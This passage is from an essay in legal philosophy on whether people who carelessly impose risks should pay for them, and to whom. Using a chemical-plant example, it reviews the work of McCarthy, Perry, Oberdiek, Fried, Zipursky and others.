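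The luck argument is that equally careless people should bear equal burdens, which leaves the size of those burdens open. If a thousand drivers glance away and one of them hits Hurt, the law could treat the drivers equally by charging none of them and compensating Hurt from taxes, or by charging each of them $5,000, as in the at-fault pool that Coleman once thought compatible with corrective justice. It would also treat them equally if it charged nobody and left Hurt without compensation.

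Waldron takes the first course and Schroeder the second. Juzaszek's *Tort liability without taking responsibility*, a reply to Enoch, shows how easily the same premise can support either. Juzaszek suggests that someone who denies outcome luck would hold people responsible for the risks they create but not for the harm that follows, and would therefore probably think no-fault compensation fairer than tort. But one could equally conclude from the same premise that Fortune should pay for the risk he created.

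Only charging Fortune supports liability without harm, and charging him requires the further premise that careless conduct alone is reason enough to make someone pay. Many people accept that premise for traffic fines. A fine also removes the inequality between Fate and Fortune, provided both pay the same amount and Fate owes nothing more. So even a successful argument for charging Fortune does not show that the money should go to the pedestrians he endangered.

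Applying the argument to victims might produce that result, but it would leave Hurt far short of full compensation, like the sick neighbours under risk-based damages, and would give money to people who had lost nothing. The reasoning would be that Hurt and the pedestrians near Fortune may have faced the same danger, and only Hurt was injured, through bad luck. If luck should make no difference, perhaps each of them should receive the same $5,000. In *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006) object instead that luck leads to unequal compensation for similar *losses*, as when one man breaks his back because of a careless driver and another because of a careful one. Their objection supports paying people according to their injuries, which would give nothing to those who escaped injury.

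The luck argument also has less force against the chemical plant than against Waldron's drivers, because luck largely decides which neighbours fall ill but has much less effect on what the plant owes. If the neighbours' risks are independent, there is roughly a 96% chance that between four and sixteen of them will fall ill, so compensating the sick will probably cost the plant fairly close to the expected $10 million.

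If a single blast would injure all thousand neighbours, however, the plant with the badly stored explosives has a 99% chance of owing nothing and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Among a hundred such plants, about ninety-nine would pay nothing, and the one that exploded would probably be unable to pay all it owed. Charging each plant $10 million in advance would raise the same $1 billion. This is a strong reason to make people pay for risks that threaten many others at once, but a regulator or a compulsory insurance fund could collect the money without giving any neighbour a claim of her own.

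## Proposals to make people pay for the risks they impose, 1981 to 2005

In the early 1980s, American law professors began proposing to charge people for the risks they impose, mainly because negligence law worked badly for injuries from asbestos, drugs and industrial chemicals. The illnesses these substances cause can take years to appear, and victims often cannot prove who made them ill. When an illness is fatal, no sum of money makes up for it.

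Two California cases had already relaxed the rules for proving causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the plaintiff's direction and one of them hit him. He could not show which, and the court let him recover from either. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage that caused cancer in some of the daughters born afterwards. The plaintiff could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court divided liability among the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. In both cases the plaintiff had been injured, and somebody's carelessness had plainly caused the injury. The reformers wanted to extend liability beyond such cases.

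### Lost chances and shares of a disease

Joseph King's 1981 article in the *Yale Law Journal* dealt with patients who were already seriously ill. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of survival with prompt treatment, a doctor carelessly misses the disease, and the patient dies. Pressman (2026) explains that under the traditional rules the family cannot recover damages, even if it proves that the doctor increased the chance of death. The family has to show that the doctor probably caused the death, but the patient would probably have died anyway. King argued that courts should treat the lost chance of survival as the injury, so if the damages for the death would be $1 million, the family should receive $400,000.

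Many American courts have since accepted some version of this for medical cases. In a draft on the subject, Simons asks whether a patient who loses a 60% chance should receive only $600,000 instead of the full million that the traditional rule allows. Simons also mentions that doctors undertake to improve their patients' chances, a consideration that does not apply to the plant.

In a 1984 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, David Rosenberg proposed that a company pay for the share of a disease in the exposed group that its product had probably caused. If the background rate were 2%, each of the thirty or so sick neighbours would receive about $333,000, and the plant would pay $10 million.

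The traditional rule would charge the plant nothing, because the chance that it caused any one illness is below 50%. Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, used a theoretical model to show that this kind of threshold can distort incentives. A company whose share of the cases always falls below the threshold has little reason to be careful. The rule can also make a company pay too much. If the release had added 3% to the background 2%, the plant would have caused thirty of fifty illnesses, and each of the fifty patients could show that the plant had probably caused her illness. The plant would then pay $50 million for $30 million of harm.

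Weinrib would object that much of this money goes to people whom the plant never wronged. Rosenberg (1996), in *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, answers such objections by asking what a rational person would choose before knowing how she will fare. He says lawyers who defend each victim's right to her own trial rarely consider that plaintiffs readily trade that right away in settlements. He thinks people facing a mass exposure would choose to have a court decide all their claims together and award averaged sums. This argument is persuasive for the thirty sick neighbours, whose practical alternative to $333,000 is nothing. It does not show that the plant wronged all thirty, but Rosenberg does not rely on that claim. He regards deterrence as the strongest justification for claims based on risk, and perhaps the only one.

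### Suing before anyone is ill

In *Probabilistic Causation and Compensation for Tortious Risk* (1985), Glen Robinson proposed letting healthy people who had been exposed to toxic substances sue for the value of the risk, instead of waiting to see whether they fell ill. He restated the proposal in 1991. Robinson limited the claim to continuing dangers, so someone whose danger had passed would get nothing. He also distinguished it from claims for worry or medical scans, which are for losses that people have already suffered.

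Vincent (2005), in *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk*, examines Robinson's claim that the change would be small. Robinson pointed out that courts already award money for harm that may never happen. For example, a man who loses a leg receives a lump sum for future care, although he may die before he needs it. Vincent replies that the lump sum is the estimated cost of an injury the man already has. That seems right, and a healthy neighbour has no injury whose future cost a court could estimate.

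Robinson also argued that if courts award a patient damages for losing a chance of something good, they should award the neighbour damages for acquiring a chance of something bad. Vincent responds by imagining someone in a room with four doors, one leading to safety and the other three to hungry lions. She compares a doctor who destroys a patient's only chance to someone who locks the safe door, which makes the occupant's death certain. She compares a company that creates a risk to someone who unlocks another lion's door, which only makes a fatal choice more likely.

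Her distinction works only if the doctor removes the whole chance. A delay that cuts a patient's chance of recovery from 60% to 30% still leaves recovery possible. Handfield and Pisciotta add that one can usually redescribe a risk as a lost chance. An exposure that raises a person's probability of cancer from 10% to 15% also lowers the probability of avoiding it from 90% to 85%.

A better reason for treating the cases differently is that King's patient is dead and the cause is uncertain, whereas the neighbour is healthy and may never be harmed. A court that accepts a probability in place of proof of causation need not accept one in place of an injury. For the same reason, *Summers* and *Sindell* do not support Robinson's proposal. The proposal may still be a good one, but it changes the law more than he claimed, and courts have mostly refused claims for exposure alone.

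The limit to continuing dangers also fits poorly with Robinson's reason for liability. If the plant owes the neighbour something because it carelessly endangered her, it is hard to see why it should stop owing her once the danger has passed without harming her. The limit makes more sense if he was treating the $10,000 as an advance on a loss she may later suffer.

### Schroeder's fund

Schroeder (1990), in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks*, proposed that people who impose risks pay into a pool according to the risk, and that people who suffer injuries draw on it. Unlike Coleman's at-fault pool, Schroeder's could charge a careless driver who had gained nothing, because he had still imposed a risk.

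Schroeder argued that it is unfair to judge people by information they did not have when they acted. By this reasoning, Waldron's two drivers, Fate and Fortune, should pay the same because they had the same information when they looked away from the road. That conclusion follows only if liability depends on blame, and Steel denies that it does in English private law.

Simons's view that corrective justice can include a duty to pay for risk allows for Schroeder's fund. Elsewhere Simons argues that principles of fault explain negligence law better than the correction of harms does. Neither argument establishes that justice requires the fund or determines what the people Fortune endangered can claim. Under the fund, Fortune would pay because he endangered them, but they would receive nothing unless somebody hurt them.

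### McCarthy's right against risk

In *Liability and risk*, the philosopher David McCarthy (1996) makes risk central to liability, rejecting the usual view that one person is liable to another only if he harmed her, and usually only if he was at fault. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) defends what he calls the Risk Thesis, the claim that each person has a right that others not impose risks of harm on her.

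The obvious objection is that such a right would forbid almost everything, including ordinary driving. McCarthy replies that infringing a right can be permissible. A man who will die without a drug his neighbour owns may take some while she is away on holiday, but he infringes her right and has to compensate her. McCarthy takes this account of rights from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, although she rejects the Risk Thesis. Whether an infringement is permissible depends on how much good it does and how heavily it burdens the right's holder. The burden of a risk is the expected harm, so ordinary driving needs little justification, and exposing somebody to intense radiation may be impossible to justify.

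McCarthy has to add a claim about intentions, and he suggests that intending a harm is harder to justify than foreseeing it. A Sunday drive for pleasure might impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives beside the road. Playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chambered gun would impose the same risk, and might give the same pleasure, but most people would condemn it.

McCarthy uses an example to argue against confining the right to high risks. A man wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a risk of one in a million. McCarthy thinks that if the first is wrong, so is the second, which can be expected to kill somebody. A right against high risks alone would protect the neighbour by the pond but none of the million. He concedes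 that nobody has a good theory of how the rights of many people add up.

In McCarthy's 1995 dissertation, *Morality and Risk*, the right against all risk means that even someone who permissibly imposes a risk has to compensate the person who bears it. The plant would therefore owe its neighbours compensation for the danger even if the only available filter cost so much that it was right not to buy one. This makes McCarthy's theory closer to strict liability than to negligence.

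### What counts as payment

McCarthy argues that there is more than one way to compensate somebody for a risk. This keeps the theory from condemning nearly all existing practice, in which people rarely pay those they endanger but do not hurt.

The simplest way is what he calls the direct payment rule, under which the plant pays each neighbour $10,000 on the day of the release. This makes her prospects as good as they were before if she is neutral about risk, meaning that she considers a 1% chance of losing $1 million as bad as a certain loss of $10,000. A neighbour who would pay $15,000 to avoid that chance needs more than $10,000.

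Under the natural lottery rule, the plant pays $1 million to each neighbour whom the release makes ill and nothing to the others. McCarthy argues that this fully compensates all thousand neighbours, because each is guaranteed from the beginning that she will be paid if she falls ill. The payment would make up for the illness, and if she stays healthy, she has suffered no harm that needs making up. Either way, she ends up no worse off than if the plant had released nothing, so her prospects are no worse either. The 990 who receive no money are like homeowners whose houses never burn down, who have benefited from their insurance without making a claim.

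The guarantee has this value only if the plant is certain to honour it, and McCarthy builds that condition into his principle. If there is a 40% chance that the company will be judgment-proof when the disease appears, each guarantee is worth $6,000, and the neighbours are $4,000 short. The guarantee also does little for a neighbour who can't prove what made her ill, or whom the disease kills. (McCarthy sets aside the fear that a known risk causes, though he suggests that a larger guaranteed payment could cover it.)

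McCarthy proposes a risk-proportionality rule to deal with the problem of proof. When someone suffers a harm, each person who endangered her pays a share of her loss equal to his share of her total risk. If the plant added 1% to a background risk of 2%, it pays a third of her loss, as Rosenberg proposed. If a second plant added another 3%, her total risk would be 6%, so the first plant would pay a sixth of her loss and the second would pay half. She bears the remaining third herself, because nobody imposed the background risk.

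For fatal diseases, McCarthy favours direct payment. In his example, scientists accidentally expose Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. She might have agreed beforehand to run so small a risk for a reasonable fee, and the scientists could pay her that fee now. The example supports his proposal because no sum could compensate her once she was dying. But a fee set after the exposure is not the same as an agreement, since Jones never had the chance to refuse.

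McCarthy thinks the natural lottery should govern most risks because it is much easier to follow. If an activity carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, direct payment requires 10,000 payments for every one that the natural lottery requires. Someone must also find out who endangered whom, and by how much. Under direct payment, the plant would have to make a thousand payments and defend its estimate of 1%, whereas under the natural lottery it would make about ten and nobody would need to know the probability. Endörfer cites a stricter version from Yunmeng Cai, who allows a risk to be imposed only if compensation is guaranteed.

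Under McCarthy's theory, every neighbour therefore has a right against the plant from the day of the release, but negligence law already entitles them to compensation if they fall sick, and that entitlement usually satisfies the right. The right makes a practical difference mainly where the entitlement is unreliable or worthless, as it often is after toxic exposure.

McCarthy denies that people have a separate right not to suffer harm, because the plant would then have to compensate a sick neighbour twice, once for the risk and once for the illness. This has the strange implication that the plant infringed the rights of the ten neighbours who fell ill no more seriously than those of the 990 who did not. The ten receive $1 million each because that is how the plant pays for a risk, not because it did anything worse to them. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks, as Zipursky does, that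 injuring a person does something to her beyond putting her at risk.

### Ten drivers

Handfield and Pisciotta add a hybrid rule, which resembles Schroeder's fund. What each person owes depends on the risk he imposed, as with direct payment, but the money goes to the people who suffer harm. In their example, each of ten drivers imposes a 5% risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. The expected cost of each risk is $10, so each driver owes $90 for the nine risks he imposes. The drivers pay only if somebody gets hurt, and an injured driver receives the full $200.

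The ten drivers create ninety risks between them, which lead on average to 4.5 injuries costing $900 in total, the same amount as their ten contributions of $90. But six injuries would cost $1,200, which is $300 more than the drivers owe, while two would leave $500 unspent. A real scheme would need many more drivers, or reserves to carry over from one year to the next.

The table applies all four rules to the plant. The third row assumes the 2% background rate, and the others assume none.

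| Rule | What the plant owes | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | $10 million now | All 1,000 neighbours, $10,000 each |
| Natural lottery | $1 million for each illness it causes, probably about $10 million | About ten sick neighbours, $1 million each |
| Risk proportionality | A third of the cost of each illness, probably about $10 million | About thirty sick neighbours, some $333,000 each |
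| Hybrid | $10 million, however many fall ill | About ten sick neighbours, $1 million each from the pool |

The hybrid rule would have suited the daughters in the DES cases, because a pool can pay a victim without knowing which contributor hurt her. It is less useful where the disease also occurs naturally, because the pool covers only harm from risks that other people imposed, and nobody can tell which ten of the thirty qualify. It also doesn't protect the neighbours if the plant becomes insolvent, unless somebody collects the $10 million in advance. Handfield and Pisciotta acknowledge that Wright would reject any such pool, because he thinks corrective justice requires whoever infringed a right to repair the infringement himself.

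### Ripstein's objection

Arthur Ripstein had already attacked proposals of this kind in *Equality, Responsibility, and the Law* (1999). He argued that they escape the arbitrariness of luck only by leaving two central features of negligence unexplained. First, liability depends on carelessness. A careful driver also imposes some risk, so he should also pay if people pay for risk. Second, the plaintiff's loss fixes the damages. If the plant's wrong was imposing a risk worth $10,000, it is puzzling that a sick neighbour should receive $1 million.

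On carelessness, Handfield and Pisciotta reply that every theory needs a baseline for deciding who imposed a risk. When a hang-glider pilot lands in a field where somebody is walking, one could say that the pilot endangered the walker or that the walker endangered himself. They propose taking the baseline from negligence law. If everyone was careful, nobody imposed a risk, and if only the pilot was careless, he imposed all the additional risk. Imposing a risk then means breaching a duty of care, so careful people owe nothing.

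They use McCarthy's guarantee to explain damages. A promise to pay all of any actual loss is one way to compensate somebody fully for a risk, so a theory based on risk can explain why a sick neighbour receives $1 million.

The second reply is stronger, but it shows only that the theory permits damages measured by the actual loss, not that justice requires them. McCarthy preferred the natural lottery largely because it saves trouble. If cars could cheaply and accurately record the danger each driver creates, that advantage would shrink, and the theory might support charging Fate and Fortune $5,000 each. Handfield and Pisciotta welcome this flexibility because they want a moral standard for reforming the law. Ripstein, who was mainly interpreting the law as it is, has reason to consider it a failure. The natural lottery also treats Fate and Fortune unequally again, although risk-based liability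 was attractive because it treated them equally.

Their reply about carelessness makes the theory match the law but doesn't explain the law. They admit that saying careful people impose no risk is something of a fiction, and they leave open whether any principled conception of risk matches the legal line between careful and careless conduct. Accepting the fiction also means giving up McCarthy's claim that people must compensate others even for risks they were right to impose. A defender of the theory can keep that claim and so keep a clear reason for payment, or can adopt the negligence baseline, but must then explain to Ripstein why only careless risks count.

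Handfield and Pisciotta need only claim that imposing a risk is a wrong, not that the risk is a harm, so they can largely accept Perry's argument that a probability is not the kind of thing that can be a harm. They acknowledge in a footnote that they leave Ripstein's broadest complaint unanswered. He thinks that liability for risk rests on a different basis from liability everywhere else in the law, so adopting it for accidents alone would be unprincipled. Handfield and Pisciotta say that answering him would require an account of the moral basis of liability in those other areas, which they cannot attempt in one paper.

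## Perry and the dispute over whether risk is itself a harm, 1995 to 2026

Coleman's duty to repair wrongful losses covers the healthy neighbours of the chemical plant only if an increased risk is itself a loss. If it is, a court could let all thousand neighbours sue without giving up the harm requirement. Stephen Perry's "Risk, Harm, and Responsibility" (1995) argues that a risk is not a harm. His argument depends on what people mean when they call something risky.

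As Handfield and Pisciotta explain, Perry distinguishes two kinds of probability. An epistemic probability is how strongly a rational person should believe something, given her evidence. An objective probability is a fact about the world that does not depend on anyone's evidence. Perry treats it as a relative frequency, meaning how often acts of a certain class lead to harm. If ten in every thousand exposures like the plant's lead to the disease, the objective risk of such an exposure is 1%.

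Epistemic risk does not plausibly count as a harm. Suppose that, on the evidence available on the day of the release, each neighbour had a 25% chance of falling ill, but scientists later discover that the substance cannot cause the disease. Perry thinks people would then say that the release had only seemed to put the neighbours at risk. It would be strange to add that the mistaken estimate had harmed them.

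### The gun that did not fire

Objective risk avoids that problem, but Perry rejects it too, for a reason that Russian roulette illustrates. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping woman and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. If his act belongs to the class of all trigger pulls with one bullet in six chambers, a sixth of which kill somebody, he imposed a one-in-six risk of death.

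But his act also belongs to narrower classes, including the class of trigger pulls with an empty chamber under the hammer, none of which kills anybody. If determinism is true, the force of the spin and the friction in the gun had already determined where the cylinder would stop, so the frequency of death among exactly similar acts is always either zero or 100 percent, and here it is zero. The sleeping woman therefore faced a risk of one in six or no risk at all, depending on which class is used.

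Perry believes that no fact about the world makes one of these classes the correct one. People generally use the narrowest class for which they know the frequencies, but then the size of the supposed harm changes as they learn more, and how badly the man harmed the woman should not depend on what anyone knows. Suppose her death would count as a loss of $6 million. On the usual figure, he cost her $1 million. If engineers later found that this model of revolver fires after only one spin in twenty, they would have to say that he had cost her $300,000.

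The plant raises the same problem. Suppose researchers discover that only people with a certain gene can get the disease, and that a hundred of the neighbours carry it. Each carrier had a 10% chance of falling ill, and the other 900 neighbours had no chance. A court that had already awarded every neighbour $10,000 for the harm of being at risk would have paid 900 people who were never in danger, and given each carrier a tenth of her expected loss. Further discoveries might divide the carriers into groups with different risks. Burri (2022) argues that principles about which risks people may impose should not refer to quantified individual risks, and should acknowledge that any figure a person could usefully consider will probably not fit her situation.

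Perry's argument is weaker if determinism is false. If an illness depends on a truly random event in a cell, even the narrowest class of exposures will have a frequency of illness between zero and one that does not depend on anyone's knowledge. Even then, nobody could say how much of the neighbours' 1% was real chance and how much was ignorance. Handfield and Pisciotta find Perry's results odd rather than absurd, though they accept that his view fits negligence law much better than the view that risk is a harm. They also point out that Perry deliberately did not claim that the law should never hold anyone liable for risk. That claim would require the further premise that the law should compensate people only for harm.

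### Interests, options and dignity

Later writers have tried to show that even a "pure" risk can be a harm. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021) defines a pure risk as one that never leads to the harm it threatens and that the person at risk never knows about. Rowe criticises three of these attempts, all of which use Joel Feinberg's definition of a harm as a setback to someone's legitimate interests.

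Claire Finkelstein, in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003), argued that people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks, by which she meant objective risks. She thought that people prefer not to be in danger and that frustrating this preference makes them worse off. Perry objected that people can prefer almost anything, including danger. John Oberdiek added that people often want what is bad for them because they don't know the facts. He argued that if only the preferences of a fully informed person count, risk disappears, because that person would already know, for example, whether a gun was going to fire.

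Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, thinks Finkelstein can answer these objections. Finkelstein can reply that a risk may not harm people who don't mind it, and that a person can know everything relevant before an event without knowing how it will turn out. Bowen objects instead that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm, and that satisfying a desire of this kind does not make a life go better. He compares someone who can reach an apple from the ground with someone who needs a ladder and finds one. The second person has satisfied an extra desire, for a ladder, but is no better off than the first. In the same way, a neighbour who was put at risk against her wishes but never fell ill still got what she wanted safety for, which was to avoid illness.

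Bowen allows that somebody might want to avoid risk for its own sake. On that basis, though, the roulette player would harm only victims who have this unusual desire, yet his act is just as serious when the victim lacks it.

In *Imposing risk*, Oberdiek (2017) appeals to a different interest. He borrows Joseph Raz's idea that people control their own lives only if they have enough acceptable options. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who never go that way or hear about the trap. Oberdiek thinks imposing a risk can narrow people's options in a similar way.

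Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. A review of his book in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review recent work, explains why. If a risk were whatever the person taking it believed it to be, nobody could fault a driver who ignored clear signs of danger. If it were a frequency, Perry's problem of choosing a reference class would return. But using evidence exposes Oberdiek to Perry's other argument. Rowe imagines that Adam is sitting on a park bench when Beth tries to shoot him with a six-chamber revolver. She reasonably believes it holds one bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. On her evidence, Adam has a one in six chance of dying, but he is perfectly safe on the bench. Rowe concludes that a risk of this kind exists only in Beth's mind and so cannot interfere with Adam's options.

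The comparison with a trap is misleading even when the belief in danger is not simply a mistake. A trap closes a path because anyone who stepped there would be caught. The neighbour who stays healthy breathed the air in her garden every day, and under determinism it was never going to make her ill, but she had no good reason to believe it was safe. Bowen adds that Oberdiek's account does not cover babies, who have no autonomy to lose, and that it is hard to say which option a sleeping woman loses when somebody plays Russian roulette on her.

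Placani (2017) makes a narrower claim in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, about risks that someone imposes on another person without consent and with the intention of harming her. She argues that whoever imposes such a risk denies the victim's moral worth and so sets back the victim's interest in dignity. Rowe replies that Beth insults Adam just as much when her gun holds a blank, so the insult comes from what she tries to do rather than from any real chance of his death. Even if Placani is right about attempted murder, her argument does not apply to the plant's managers, who were careless but did not intend to hurt anyone.

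### The bingo machine

Rowe also argues against treating objective risk as a harm. Beth aims a gun at Adam and connects it to a lottery machine with twenty balls, so that it will fire if number 13 comes out. Rowe asks when the risk harms Adam. The risk cannot harm him before Beth starts the machine, because there is no risk yet, or when the ball comes out, because the result is then settled. That leaves the time while the balls are tumbling. But suppose a perfect predictor can tell that number 13 will not come out. A guardian who knew of the prediction and cared only about Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine. If the risk were a harm, the guardian should be willing to pay something.

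Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers by redefining objective risk as the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would have if she knew as much as anyone could know. A risk in this sense depends on facts outside anyone's mind, so it can interfere with a person's interest in safety even if that person is unaware of it. If the perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner would know that number 13 will not come out. Adam would then face no risk, and the example could not show that a risk is harmless. If the prediction is impossible, the risk is real, and the guardian may have a reason to pay.

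This answers Rowe's example but does little to help the neighbours. On Stefánsson's definition, the 990 who stay healthy were harmed only if no possible investigation on the day of the release could have shown that they would escape. Nobody knows whether that is true, and a court could not find out. Rowe similarly says that people usually cannot tell whether they are imposing an objective risk, or how large it is.

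Treating risk as a harm also brings back the double payment that McCarthy wanted to avoid, since the plant would owe each of the ten sick neighbours $1,010,000. One could reply that the illness absorbs the earlier harm, but it is hard to see why a separate harm would disappear when the illness occurs. It is simpler to say that each neighbour faced one possible loss, the illness, and that 990 of them did not suffer it.

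### Wronged without being harmed

Perry's argument does not excuse the roulette player. Bowen, who also denies that risk is a harm, assumes throughout that what the player does to the sleeping woman matters morally. According to Placani, Perry wrote in 2001 that a risk of harm might be a wrong even though it cannot be a harm.

Handfield and Pisciotta explain that both can be true because whether someone is worse off does not depend on the evidence, but whether someone acted wrongly often does. They follow Perry in judging responsibility by epistemic risk, meaning the danger a person should have recognised by reasonable standards of reasoning, whatever he actually believed. If physicists later proved that the revolver's cylinder was bound to stop at an empty chamber, nobody would withdraw the charge against the man who pulled the trigger, because he had no way of knowing that.

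Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that his act wronged the *woman*. Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote of a similar case that it did not seem obvious to her that the player had infringed any right of his victim. Heidi Hurd went further in "The Deontology of Negligence" (1996). According to Placani, Hurd argued that calling the risk of a wrong a wrong is viciously circular. The difficulty seems to be that "wrong" then appears in its own definition. If a risk of wronging someone is a wrong, so is a risk of that risk, and so on.

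Perry's later work suggests an answer. In a 2003 article quoted in Fried (2012), *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, he described a "second order interest" that derives from people's basic interest in not being physically injured. This interest can give a person a right that others not try to injure her, even though a failed attempt does not harm her. A definition that begins with physical injury is not circular, because physical injury can be described without mentioning risk. Nor does it produce an endless series of further wrongs, because a risk of a risk is only a smaller risk. If the plant's managers run a 10% chance of a release that would give each neighbour a 1% chance of disease, they impose a 0.1% chance of disease on each.

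Perry's example concerns someone who tries to injure another person, so it does not settle whether people have a similar right against carelessness. In "Torts, Rights, and Risk" (2014), he examined the duty of care and how risk relates to rights as well as to harm. Bowen cites that chapter, along with Oberdiek's work and McCarthy's defence of a right against risk, for the idea that the sleeping woman has an important right that the roulette player not endanger her. If careless people can infringe a right like hers, the plant has wronged all thousand neighbours even though it has not yet harmed any of them. Defenders of the harm requirement would then need an argument other than the claim that nothing wrong has happened to the neighbours yet.

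### Fried's challenge

Barbara Fried thinks much of this debate tries to solve a problem that does not exist. She criticizes non-consequentialists, who believe that people's rights limit what others may do to them for the sake of a greater total benefit. Most defenders of corrective justice hold this view. Non-consequentialists object to adding up costs and benefits across different people, and Fried asks what they would use instead to decide which risks people may take.

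She argues that theories of corrective justice have mostly addressed who pays when risky conduct injures someone, not which risky conduct a state should allow. They seem to address both questions only because negligence law uses a single finding, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, to answer both.

Fried also argues that injuring someone and endangering someone are the same conduct, viewed after the outcome is known and before. A person deciding what to do doesn't yet know the outcome, so a rule that condemns an act because of how it turned out cannot guide the decision. She imagines a company's vaccine against AIDS that saves thousands of lives in its first year and kills one person. If a court holds that the company broke a "duty not to injure", the company needs to know whether to go on selling the vaccine. The duty makes sense if it means only that the company must compensate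 the family, but then it is a rule about compensation rather than conduct.

Fried also thinks it doesn't help to say that the conduct must be "wrongful" or "unreasonable" as well as harmful. Non-consequentialists usually explain these words by comparing the likelihood and size of the harm with the burden of avoiding it, which looks to Fried like the cost-benefit analysis they reject. The idea that a risk expresses contempt, she points out, does not explain what is wrong with driving at 45 miles an hour in a 30 zone, and firing a gun at someone's head is wrong mainly because it might kill the person.

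Her point about guidance is sound, but it does not affect a right against unreasonable risk, because people can apply such a right using the evidence they have before they act. Perry's derived right is of this kind. Fried acknowledges this but asks what practical difference it makes to separate the interest in not being endangered from the interest in not being injured. The distinction affects the remedy. A neighbour the plant has injured needs compensation, while one it has only endangered might have a claim to an injunction or a token sum.

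Her point about cost-benefit analysis is harder to answer. One reply is to compare people one at a time instead of adding up their losses. Suppose the plant has only 150 neighbours, with a total expected loss of $1.5 million, and the filter costs $2 million, which the plant would pass on to 10,000 customers at $200 each. Under cost-benefit analysis, the plant should not buy the filter. But each customer would lose only $200 with it, while each neighbour has an expected loss of $10,000 without it, so the plant should buy it if we compare individuals. Fried asks only that an alternative separate permissible from impermissible risks. This rule does that, and it is not equivalent to cost-benefit analysis.

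The rule can give implausible answers. It would require the same $2 million filter to protect a single neighbour, and it would permit some conduct that should be forbidden. In McCarthy's example of the poisoned river, a million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk of death. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, each person's risk is worth $10, so a man could pour in the chemical to save himself $100, although he should expect to kill somebody. Anyone who corrects the rule by considering how many people are at risk moves back towards the method that Fried says non-consequentialists cannot avoid.

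A better answer is that adding up costs and benefits may be the right way to set the standard of care but does not determine whom a breach wrongs. Two companies may choose a delivery date purely for profit, but a supplier who misses it still wrongs the customer and nobody else. Likewise, a town may choose a speed limit by counting accidents and delays, but a driver who races past a pedestrian at 45 may wrong her and not a man in another town. As Fried would point out, this answer gives up any independent view about which risks are acceptable. She remarks of a similar proposal that any welfarist could live with it. But a theory of who can complain about a breach does not need such a view.

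Fried's explanation of the harm requirement is more favourable to the neighbours than Weinrib's. She says that tort plaintiffs usually have to prove harm because they seek compensation, so the requirement reflects the remedy they want and not the extent of their rights. On this view, a healthy neighbour who seeks a different remedy should not need to prove that the plant has harmed her. But Fried expects few such cases, because a plaintiff rarely learns of a danger in time to stop it and would still have to meet the strict test for an injunction. She thinks harm is prevented mainly by regulators, who can act before anyone is hurt and without waiting for a plaintiff.

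## Civil recourse: a power to answer a wrong, 1998 to 2020

Fried's explanation of the harm requirement separates whether a person may sue from what she may get. The American law professor Benjamin Zipursky had drawn a similar distinction in 1998, and later developed it with John Goldberg. Under their civil recourse theory, tort law gives a person who has been wronged a power to act against the wrongdoer through the courts. Goldberg and Zipursky mostly reject claims for risk alone, although this power does not depend on a loss and so might seem to help the healthy neighbours of the chemical plant.

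### No duty to pay until someone sues

Coleman's later theory holds that a person who wrongfully injures another acquires a duty to repair the loss. Zipursky (2003), in *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice*, replies that tort law contains no such duty. Someone who misses a payment under a contract has already broken a legal duty, and an insurer that refuses to honour a policy can face extra liability for refusing. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg, however, can keep his money and wait for her to sue, even if he knows he will lose. If she never sues, he has broken no legal duty by not paying. (The contrast is less sharp than it looks. One of the signs of a prior duty to pay in contract is that interest runs from before the judgment, but as Zipursky mentions elsewhere in the article, tort plaintiffs often receive such interest too.)

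In the vocabulary of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, the driver has a *liability*, meaning that somebody else has a power to change his legal position. On this account, a judgment for the cyclist permits her to take money that she was not allowed to take before. The judgment resembles a prison sentence, which specifies what the state may do to a convict.

Zipursky accepts that people may have a moral duty to pay before anyone sues them, but he doubts the amount would match what courts award. In his example, a lawyer invites her colleagues to dinner, and one of them tears a knee ligament on her badly shovelled driveway. His damages come to $555,000, although his medical insurance has already paid $240,000 of his bills. Few people would think she had a moral duty to pay him the whole sum, and many would first ask how rich each of them was, which courts don't consider.

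He uses the same point to answer Waldron, who thought it unfair that a moment's carelessness could leave a driver owing millions. If the law only lets the victim collect the money, it does not imply that the driver had a moral duty to pay. This answers a complaint about what the law implies, but it does not spare the driver from bankruptcy.

Zipursky argues that the victim has this power because the state has taken away others. A homeowner may not take $200 from the wallet of the man who broke his fence. Because the state forbids this, it owes the homeowner another way to respond, an entitlement Zipursky calls the principle of civil recourse. The state therefore bears the duty that corresponds to the homeowner's right of action. Zipursky compares this right to the right to self-defence, which is also an exception to the general ban on acting against other people, although self-defence responds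 to a wrong that is about to happen and a lawsuit to one that already has.

### Remedies that repair no loss

If courts enforced only a duty to repair losses, they would have no reason to award nominal or punitive damages, or to order a factory to stop polluting. Zipursky argues that a court first decides whether the defendant wronged the plaintiff and then decides what the plaintiff may do about it. The remedy is usually compensation, but the court can order others.

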